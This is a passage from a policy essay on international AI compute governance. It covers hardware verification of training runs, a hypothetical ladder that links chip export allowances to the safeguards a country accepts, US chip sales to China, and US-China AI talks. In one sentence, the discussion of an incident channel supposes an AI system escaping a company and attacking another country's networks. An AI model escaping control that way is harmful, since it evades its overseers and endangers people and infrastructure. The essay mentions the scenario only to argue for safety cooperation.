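The two estimates differ mainly because Harack and colleagues rely more on devices outside the chip, which companies could add to existing servers. They think these devices might take only several months to design, build and install, which looks optimistic for a worldwide system. Baker and colleagues point out that accurate checks might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. They also note that several problems in interpreting the readings remain unsolved. The five years would also begin only when governments started to fund the work.

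An agreement could start sooner with cruder methods. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to the chips at first and develop better tools later. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also allow limits on the speed of the chips or the connections between them, to make training easier to tell apart from running a finished model. As a fallback, if inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Shutdown is the most reliable method available because anyone can check whether a machine is off. But a buyer who accepted limits to get chips would be unhappy to see them idle, so a trade of chips for safeguards can't use this fallback very often.

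### Reassurance against secrecy

Even with better monitoring tools, states may still refuse inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2019 that this reluctance can prevent arms control altogether. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much about the other's strength that the other is safer refusing it. If every possible inspection is either too weak to reassure or too revealing to accept, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even when limits would benefit both.

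Inspection is harder to reconcile with secrecy for AI than for missiles. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but the files needed to repeat a training run are enough to reproduce the model. Military use adds to the problem, since the same data center may also be used to analyze intelligence. The location of the chips is much less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although this could have helped an enemy to target them.

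The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the study by Harack and colleagues, describes the ideal as a check that shows one side that the other is following the rules while the important secrets of both stay safe. Harack and colleagues suggest a way to come close to it:

1. Hardware in the developer's data center produces a cryptographic commitment to the code, data and weights it uses. Like the hash in Shavit's scheme, this is a short string that fixes what the developer can later claim without revealing it.
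2. The developer sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitment and run the agreed tests on them.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The last step is the important one because it keeps a frontier model's weights, which can take up terabytes, quite safe. If guards let 1,000 bits of results out of the building each day, smuggling out one terabyte hidden in those results would take about 22 million years. Ideas are less safe, because 1,000 bits can hold a short sentence, and a few weeks of sentences could describe a better way to train a model. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer's own staff check both the content and the amount of what leaves, and search people at the door.

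Both governments would still have to trust the hardware. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished state-of-the-art chip without destroying it. An advantage of keeping the verification devices separate from the AI chip is that they can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture under joint supervision. For armed forces that won't reveal where they work, Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of data centers in containers, which inspectors would examine before the owner moved them to a secret location. They list whether monitoring would remain reliable after the move as an open research question.

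Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If he is right, engineering could partly solve Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, and money spent on it now would make more agreements possible later. But the methods have had little testing against the kind of opponent they would face in practice, and a government has to decide whether to admit inspectors before it knows how well its secrets would be protected. Scher and colleagues accept that their checks might leak sensitive information and consider the risk worth taking, because they expect the alternative to be extinction. A government less worried about extinction will probably want the neutral data center finished and tested before it agrees to inspections.

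## Ranking countries by safeguards accepted instead of by alliance

A government that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy and will want more chips in return. American rules since 2025 offer little such reward, because what a country can buy depends mostly on its relations with Washington. Holland & Knight point out that even Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule because of the group their country is in. Designers without separate approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) face immediate disruption. A supplier could instead publish a list of safeguards and give a country more access as it accepts more of them.

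### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. It limits the total number of chips a country may own, including those bought in earlier years. Each step includes the ones above it in the table, and the last column uses the same rate per H100 as before.

| What the country has accepted | H100-equivalents it may own | Time they need for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
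| Nothing | 500 | 16 years |
| It registers every chip | 2,000 | 4 years |
| It reports large training runs | 7,000 | 14 months |
| It admits inspectors | 100,000 | 29 days |
| It seeks approval before any run above a threshold | 500,000 | 6 days |

The number of chips a country is allowed depends on how long the supplier would have to react to a forbidden training run. Until inspectors arrive, the supplier can rely only on the country's own reports of how it uses its chips, so the ladder allows the country too few to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Such a run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, which gives inspectors about as long to notice it as the IAEA allows itself to notice missing plutonium. A country that admits inspectors is therefore allowed fourteen times as many chips as one that only reports.

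If a country had 500,000 chips, inspectors would have less than a week to act, so the chips would have to block a large training run until the agreed parties had signed an approval. Ansari finds that such enforcement doesn't yet exist in a form suitable for governance, so no supplier could safely offer the top allowance today.

Suppose there are three countries: an ally of the supplier, a non-ally and a rival. The ally registers its chips because it has agreed to help stop smuggling, but it has no rules on training. The non-ally, which has no defense ties with the supplier, admits inspectors to all its data centers but decides for itself which training runs to allow. The rival registers its chips and reports its large runs but lets nobody in to check.

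| Country | Chips under tiers like the Diffusion Rule's | Chips under the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with no training rules | No cap | 2,000 |
| Non-ally with full inspection | 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement | 100,000 |
| Rival with reporting only | None | 7,000 |

The ranking reflects what the supplier knows about each country's AI training. The supplier has some account of the rival's large training runs and none of the ally's, so the rival gets more chips, even though the ally's soldiers might fight beside the supplier's. The rival gets only 5,000 extra chips because its account may be false.

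Tiers based on alliance don't account for accidents and carelessness in allied countries. A company in an allied country could train a dangerous model without testing it, or leave the weights where a thief could copy them, and the country would still receive chips. Tiers also count chips by where they are, though their users may be in another country. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, by Singh, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Unlike a country's tier, an inspection of a data center's customers would reveal a large foreign tenant.

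The ladder does not address military use. The rival could run finished models on its 7,000 chips for its air force or its spies without starting a training run large enough to report. Better hardware would help little here. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a chip could hardly detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. Likewise, a search for software flaws can serve a defender or an attacker. Alliance tiers do address this problem, though crudely, by refusing chips to countries whose armies the supplier fears.

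### Certified chips and graduated penalties

Some designs already tie access to safeguards, though nobody has proposed exactly this ladder. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes ranking chips instead of countries. At the time, a company in certain less trusted countries could buy 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. Burga would cut this to 200, but let the company buy up to 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate from BIS. The countries would include India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

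To earn the certificate, a chip model would have to resist tampering. It would also have to let officials check regularly that the chip hasn't moved to a forbidden destination, become much less useful for forbidden purposes such as training models with military uses, or both. A tamper-resistant chip could therefore qualify through location checks alone, and its owner could still train whatever the hardware allowed.

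The reward would go mainly to the chipmaker. At the $25,000 per chip that Burga's figures imply, a certificate would allow another $37.5 million in license-free sales a year to each such customer. His plan gives engineers a reason to build safeguards, which a system for ranking countries would also need. But the buyer's government would gain nothing by passing a law on training, so the plan gives governments no reason to accept limits.

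Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard, which supports his view that companies will add a security feature to escape export restrictions. The rule is weaker evidence that a security feature on a chip would resist attack, because someone who intercepts encrypted data lacks the key, while a chip's owner can take the device apart and spend months attacking it. Burga accepts that a determined government might defeat the protections, so he wouldn't use them to open sales to China or Russia.

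The license exception he wanted to amend ended in November 2026 with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. BIS could still use the idea, for example by exempting certified chips from the new license requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, would apply safeguards even to adversaries. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. He proposes chips with attestation, meaning that the hardware signs statements about its own condition and use, and he argues that the built-in constraints would bind whoever ended up with the chips. This is his sharpest disagreement with Burga, and Burga's caution seems wiser until somebody has tested the protections against a state. Gomes would start with three rules:

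- A training run above a set size leaves a signed record of the compute it used and the chips involved.
- A model trained with roughly a frontier amount of compute runs only on attested machines, so that nobody can copy it elsewhere.
- Chips report at regular intervals that they are still following the rules. A chip that misses its report loses some capability but doesn't shut down.

These rules count as reporting on the ladder, although a signed record from a chip is harder to falsify than a letter from a ministry. None of them limits the size of a training run. Gomes would add closer scrutiny when computing patterns don't match the declared work, a credible outsider reports a violation, a scheduled report fails to arrive, or a run exceeds an agreed threshold.

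Penalties would also rise in stages. A first violation would bring closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. If the violation continued, the country would temporarily lose its certification. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international body, and member states could then restrict chip exports or access to shared computing. This improves on Chips for Peace, which has no formal penalty between a bad report and expulsion. Buyers know that a supplier is more likely to pause deliveries for six months than to cut them off completely.

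Existing chips are a weakness of the plan because most of the features would come only with new ones. Ten thousand existing H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. Gomes compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over many years, but those chemicals did their damage more gradually.

The November 2026 rule weakly resembles a ranking by safeguards. For the five listed countries, BIS considers how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Both factors concern diversion. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the announcement that his government could help American officials check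 companies there. Singapore had already worked with the United States on a site check at the data center company Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS still listed the country. The published factors don't specify how much cooperation would be enough.

### What a published ladder would offer

Ranking countries by the safeguards they accept would give those outside the favored group a way to get more chips. When BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it cited diplomatic tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). Poland and Switzerland were in that tier, and neither could leave it through its own decisions. Under a safeguards ranking, either could have admitted inspectors, knowing how many chips it would get in return.

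Companies could also plan around such a rule. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said of the November controls' effect on data center projects, "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits." A bank can lend more easily against a published allowance than against a case-by-case review. Data center companies might lobby their governments to accept inspection, since they would profit from the larger allowance.

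The ladder would give allies a reason to regulate too. An ally with no cap gains no chips by supervising its developers. On the ladder, the ally in the example could own 98,000 more chips, worth about $2.45 billion at $25,000 each, if it reported its training runs and let inspectors in.

Nobody knows how strongly buyers would respond. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said the Diffusion Rule's country caps were meant to push companies toward a vetted status with higher limits (Khaleej Times, *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*). The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone could see whether the caps had that effect.

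### Defection, shrinking allowances and discretion

Because the ladder gives the most chips to countries that have accepted the most safeguards, a country could also comply for a few years to get chips and then defect. If the non-ally expelled its inspectors, it would keep its 100,000 H100s. Spreading deliveries over four years would help only at first, when a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 116 days on the first year's 25,000 chips.

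Hardware might still partly constrain a country after it left. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that export rules could require chips that wipe their memory or disable themselves if an untrusted government seizes them. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose built-in rules change only when all or most member states sign the update, so the chips owned by a state that left would still run under the old rules. That state could gradually escape the rules if it could make its own chips, but the other members would have time to react.

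Chips that only record and prove what they have done give less protection. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could let some of its chips "go missing", move them to a secret data center and deny involvement. The denial is believable only if chips sometimes do go missing, so better controls on ordinary smuggling also make this kind of cheating harder.

A ladder meant to limit how quickly countries could reach a fixed capability would also need smaller chip allowances over time. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of three each year, as assumed earlier, 7,000 chips that would take 14 months to reach it today would take less than five months a year from now. To keep the same margin, the supplier would have to cut the allowance to about 2,300 chips, even for a country that had kept every promise. The supplier could announce the yearly cuts in advance, but it would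 have to guess how fast the compute requirement will fall.

Suppliers want discretion. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes approval for most sales to some groups of countries and denial for most sales to arms-embargoed ones, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Because these are only presumptions, officials can make exceptions, which helps a government that wants investment or military cooperation in return for chips. Discretion can also be prudent, since an intelligence agency may learn that a country with a perfect inspection record plans to abandon its safeguards, but be unable to explain how it knows. The nuclear suppliers waived their own safeguards rule for India when they wanted closer ties, and a chip supplier would face similar requests.

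### Alliance as the ceiling

A hybrid could keep some of that discretion. A country's alliance status would cap the number of chips it may own, and the safeguards it accepts would determine how much of that cap it can use. The Diffusion Rule was already a partial hybrid, since companies outside the favored countries could raise their limits by meeting security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* summarizes the rule's aim as access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". A hybrid focused on AI training would keep this structure but change the conditions buyers must accept.

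In another invented example, the ceiling is 500,000 H100-equivalents for an ally, 200,000 for a non-ally and 10,000 for a rival. A country may use 10 percent of its ceiling once it registers its chips, 25 percent if it also reports large training runs, 60 percent if it admits inspectors and all of it if it seeks advance approval.

| Country | Ceiling | Share it may use | Chips | Time they need for 10²⁶ FLOP |
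|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally with no training rules | 500,000 | 10 percent | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Non-ally with full inspection | 200,000 | 60 percent | 120,000 | 24 days |
| Rival with reporting only | 10,000 | 25 percent | 2,500 | 3 years |

Under the hybrid, the inspected non-ally still gets more chips than the unregulated ally, and the ally could increase its allowance tenfold through safeguards alone. The rival gets too few chips for a large run in any useful time, and fewer to turn over to its army than under the ladder. But the ally could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months unmonitored, a risk that the ladder avoids. The supplier could reduce that risk by granting only 1 percent for registration, but this would leave the ally with 5,000 chips and probably cause a diplomatic crisis for the supplier.

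The hybrid gives the rival little reason to cooperate. A rival that accepted every safeguard would get 10,000 chips, a fiftieth of the ally's ceiling. The United States has been more generous in practice. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 let exporters ship to China and Macau up to half as many units of an eligible chip as they ship to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users, and the rules on military use still apply. These conditions mainly limit quality, since only certain lower-performance chips are eligible. A supplier could limit both quantity and quality, offering a rival more chips, but slower ones, in return for inspection.

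A supplier could also suddenly cut a ceiling based on alliance during a tariff dispute. To make moving up the ranking worthwhile, the supplier could fix ceilings for three years at a time, roughly the shortest useful life of an AI chip, and apply any cut only to later sales. It should also publish the ceiling and the safeguards share separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes export quantities that reflect safety, geopolitics and development together. If a supplier combined all three in a single figure, a country with a low allowance couldn't tell whether better safeguards would raise it.

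### Who would judge compliance

Under Burga's plan, BIS would certify each chip model and could revoke the certificate at its discretion. He describes the agency as chronically short of money and staff, so chipmakers would have to show that their chips qualify, and the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help check their evidence. This could work for American products, but a foreign government would have more reason to distrust BIS's judgment of that government's conduct, because BIS also weighs American foreign policy when it decides on licenses.

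Gomes would create regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN or the South American trade bloc Mercosur to verify compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local law. Buyers would probably accept these authorities more readily than BIS, but the United States might not, because four of the five countries it lists as diversion risks belong to ASEAN and the fifth, Brazil, belongs to Mercosur. Those countries would help choose who checks their compliance.

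Disabling chips remotely requires even more trust than inspecting them. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could put off buyers even in allied countries. He would therefore require several parties to sign before anyone slowed a chip or revoked its license, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person to unlock them. Independent auditors could read a record of every such action. However, Aarne and Petrie point out that if every state had to sign updates to the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them could block the fix.

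Under the hybrid, an international body and the supplier could divide the work. The body, with inspectors from both buyer and supplier countries, would check whether the registered chips were in place, whether inspectors got in and whether large training runs had approval. The supplier alone would set a country's ceiling, and the body's findings would determine how much of it the country could use. A government that lost access to chips would then know whether the cause was a failed inspection or a dispute with Washington, and Washington couldn't present a diplomatic dispute as an inspection failure.

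## Whether China, the United States and other states would join

Fair allowances and impartial inspectors would achieve little if the states with the most chips stayed outside the agreement. A government deciding whether to join has to compare very different things, including chips, safety, secrecy and lost opportunities. If it could put them all on one scale, it would join when

q(1 − s)V + R > c + L

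where:

- V is the value of full access to chips;
- s is the share of that value it can supply itself;
- q is the chance that suppliers keep their promise to sell;
- R is what it gains from greater safety;
- c is the cost of the safeguards, including any secrets that inspectors learn;
- L is the value of the training it gives up.

Suppliers can reward a state only with chips it can't make itself, which are worth (1 − s)V, and a cautious buyer multiplies that value by q, its level of trust in the suppliers. With the invented values V = 100, c = 20, L = 30 and R = 0, a state that supplies a tenth of its own needs joins if 90q exceeds 50, which requires q above about 0.56. A state that supplies 60 percent of its needs would gain at most 40 and give up 50, so it wouldn't join even if it trusted the suppliers completely.

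| Share the state supplies itself | Joins if q exceeds (R = 0) | Joins if q exceeds (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | Never joins | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | Never joins | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Never joins | Never joins |

If R were above 50, the state would join without any chips on offer.

The condition covers only one decision at one moment, although s rises as a state builds factories. It omits penalties for staying out and the option of signing and then cheating. It assumes each state has one view, although its companies may want chips that its security officials distrust. It also treats R and L as fixed, although both depend on who else joins.

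Another omission that matters a lot for policy is that a state may be able to buy, rent or smuggle chips without accepting any safeguards. Those chips weaken the offer just as chips it makes itself do. A state that makes 30 percent of the chips it needs and gets another 20 percent this way is in the same position as one with s = 0.5.

### How many chips China makes

Outside estimates of China's own AI chip supply vary widely. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration estimated Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. SemiAnalysis expected about 650,000 of these to be 910Cs, then Huawei's best chip. It forecast only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026 because US controls keep China short of high-bandwidth memory, according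 to *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper by the conservative think tank American Compass. The paper also roughly estimates that only 30 to 50 percent of the chips on a Chinese wafer work, compared with more than 90 percent for manufacturers allied with the United States.

The usual comparison is with Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's processing power 32 percent above the 910C's, so a 910C counts as about 0.76 H100-equivalents. Huawei's plans include no rival to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities. Treasury Secretary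 Scott Bessent said that month that China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending American policy at the time.

Whether China can make enough chips for itself depends on what it wants them for. On the lowest estimate, which treats all 200,000 Ascends as 910Cs, its 2025 output was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. On the higher estimate, the 910Cs alone would be enough for about seventeen. The true numbers are lower because Ascend chips are less reliable than Nvidia's and their software is less mature, but even at half the efficiency, one year's production would be enough for two such runs.

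Matching American developers is much harder. If frontier training runs have grown at the rate Belfield's figures imply, one in late 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 375,000 H100s running for 100 days. China's 2025 chip output might be enough for one such run on the high estimate, with few chips left to serve customers, but not on the low one. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has about ten times as much total computing power as China. The offer of chips therefore gives China a reason to accept limits if it mainly wants to keep up, but almost none if it mainly wants to be able to train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP, which it can already do.

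### The H200 sales and Beijing's refusal

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Besides the quantity cap and screening duties already described, the January 2026 rule required an independent American laboratory to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The United States also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. None of these conditions limited what a buyer could train. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculated that the cap could allow up to two million sales.

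Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips, and three of them, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, received permission to buy more than 400,000 between them. The checks on buyers seem weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes how New York Times reporters visited the registered address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found no staff or office equipment. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

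Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips for training and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. By August they were approving imports case by case and required each company to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November.

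That month, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending on 25 October, which is enough for only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Intermediaries may own many of the others, Nvidia may not have counted them as sold, or the estimate may be wrong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China and hasn't explained why, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

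Chinese companies want more computing power than their government lets them import, so weak demand doesn't explain the refusal. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than six million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies had also ordered more than three million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

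Beijing has turned down large numbers of good chips that came with no limits on training, so it would be unlikely to admit inspectors to get the same chips. China also has reason to be cautious because American policy changes often. Washington announced a ban on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, reversed it within months, allowed the more powerful H200 in December and tightened the rules on rented chips the following November. A Chinese official could reasonably set q well below the 0.71 that a state with s = 0.3 would need. Turning away imports also guarantees customers for China's own chipmakers, which should raise s over time.

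A better offer, such as newer chips or deliveries guaranteed for several years, might still work. But according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If Beijing believes him, it may expect to get those chips by waiting.

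Chinese developers also have other ways around the controls. Estimates of the number of American AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 range from tens to hundreds of thousands, and AI Frontiers reports that ByteDance and Alibaba used large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Remote access could supply a large share of China's AI computing, according to the Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier. The November rule may reduce that share, which would restore some of the value of a conditional offer of chip access, although nobody has made such an offer.

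### Sell, ration or refuse

Selling chips without safeguards uses up the supplier's leverage. AI Frontiers points out that American companies cannot control how customers use chips they have sold, and that 100 of 103 Chinese models developed in 2024 used American hardware. It prefers that American cloud companies rent out chips located in the United States or closely allied countries, where they could vet each customer and detect a large training run. Rentals would also suit a trade of access for safeguards, because the provider can withdraw them. Beijing would probably dislike this, because renting chips leaves users even more dependent on the supplier than importing them. But China's own policy already keeps many Chinese companies' H200s off the mainland. If those chips end up in third countries, foreign inspectors might be able to reach them without entering China.

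A supplier that sells chips loses leverage over the buyer but regains it as the chips age and need replacing. The loss is permanent only if the buyer learns to do without imports in the meantime. Supporters and critics of chip sales disagree about whether the sales delay or hasten that.

Supporters say that sales preserve China's dependence on American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Trump said in November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). This argument has some force, because engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and every H200 sold takes a possible order from Huawei. In the terms used above, steady sales would keep s low.

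This argument depends on Chinese companies choosing their own chips, and the past year has weakened it. When Chinese officials limit imports and steer inference to domestic processors, Huawei has a market regardless of which exports Washington allows. Dependence also helps with safeguards only if the supplier eventually requires them. The January rule did not require them, and a buyer that had received chips for years without inspections would see a later demand for inspections as a broken promise.

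American Compass would ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities. It argues that China lets foreign companies into its market only long enough to learn their methods and replace them, as it did in solar panels and telecommunications. It also thinks any chip sold to a Chinese company may benefit the Chinese military, which has reportedly tried to get H20 chips. As with the ladder, training safeguards would do little about that danger.

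However, a permanent ban is as useless for a trade as unconditional sales. It sets q to zero, so China would accept limits only for its own safety. The supplier keeps its leverage but never uses it, and meanwhile China has a strong reason to replace the chips it can't buy. A ban that the United States offered to lift in return for inspections would be different. Belfield proposes something close to that, but American Compass does not.

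A middle course is to ration chip sales to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan would let China buy only chips that match its own widely available ones, in quantities that keep the American advantage in total computing power at around eight or nine to one. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 10, a ratio of eight to one would let China increase its total by a quarter, to 12.5. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

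Both plans depend on knowing how many chips China has, but estimates of a single company's annual output differ fourfold. Both also base limits on the size of China's stock, regardless of how the chips are used. Under Moolenaar's rule, a Chinese company that had trained nothing dangerous could lose its imports because Huawei produced more chips. But the difference between the ten-to-one and eight-to-one ratios could be offered in exchange for monitoring. A supplier could sell the extra 2.5 units only to data centers that admit inspectors, which would be a modest reward and a fairly low-risk experiment.

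### Would the United States limit its own developers?

The offer of chips gives the United States almost no reason to join. It relies on factories in Taiwan, but as with Belfield's agreement, nobody seriously expects its allies to withhold chips from it. Its s is therefore close to 1, and it would join only if R exceeded c + L, that is, if it valued the added safety more than the combined cost of inspection and the training its companies gave up.

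The United States has accepted nothing like a binding limit so far. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The audits could help a later agreement, since somebody would already have experience inspecting these companies. But a foreign government can't rely on a promise that a company can drop at will, and auditing a training run doesn't limit its size.

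The president has rejected stricter rules, saying the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same period he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Bessent, who is more hawkish on China than the Commerce Secretary, wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. On that view L is very large, because a pause would give up that defense as well as the profits.

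Some of the companies want to go further than their government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November about losing control of superintelligence and said researchers would have to leave the "default path". After reading his essay, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

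It is telling that Anthropic acted alone on evaluators but not on pace. Admitting evaluators costs a company some secrecy, while slowing down alone costs it customers and staff. Governments have the same problem. The invented numbers below show how a power's decision could depend on the other's, leaving out any chips it might receive:

| | The other power stays out | The other power joins |
|---|---|---|
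| Gain in safety, R | 5 | 40 |
| Cost of safeguards, c | 20 | 20 |
| Training given up, L | 30 | 10 |
| Net result of joining | −45 | +10 |

L falls when the rival joins because much of the value of a large training run comes from staying ahead. With these numbers, either power would join if it were sure the other would comply, and refuse if it expected the other to cheat. It would need to be more than 82 percent confident of compliance, because the loss from being deceived is four and a half times the gain from mutual restraint. The calls for pacing suggest that some American companies believe they face a situation like this, though the US government has so far talked mostly about L.

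### The dialogue with China

China and the United States have at least begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argued that the talks could show Washington how far China had advanced and what worried it. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

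The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). An incident channel could be valuable even without limits on training. If an AI system escaped from a company in one country and attacked networks in the other, officials could explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for a deliberate attack.

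Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has put this in a written statement or explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese account, which was more general, Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

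Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. If such incidents continue, American officials may value R more. For now, the announcement is mainly evidence that Trump's opposition to global regulation doesn't extend to every arrangement with China.

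None of this exchanges chips for safeguards. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention AI chips, and a promise about military decisions doesn't limit training. The two governments seem to be treating chips as a trade dispute and AI safety as a separate subject. Keeping them separate may make each easier to discuss, but it prevents the governments from trading one for the other.

If they did link the two, China would have leverage too. It supplies minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It had also threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. If the United States cut off China's chips over a forbidden training run, China could cut off minerals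 in return, and that risk might make American officials hesitate to enforce the agreement. The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before then, in Miami in December, and Democrats have signaled they will push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January.

### Supply-chain states, Gulf buyers and poorer countries

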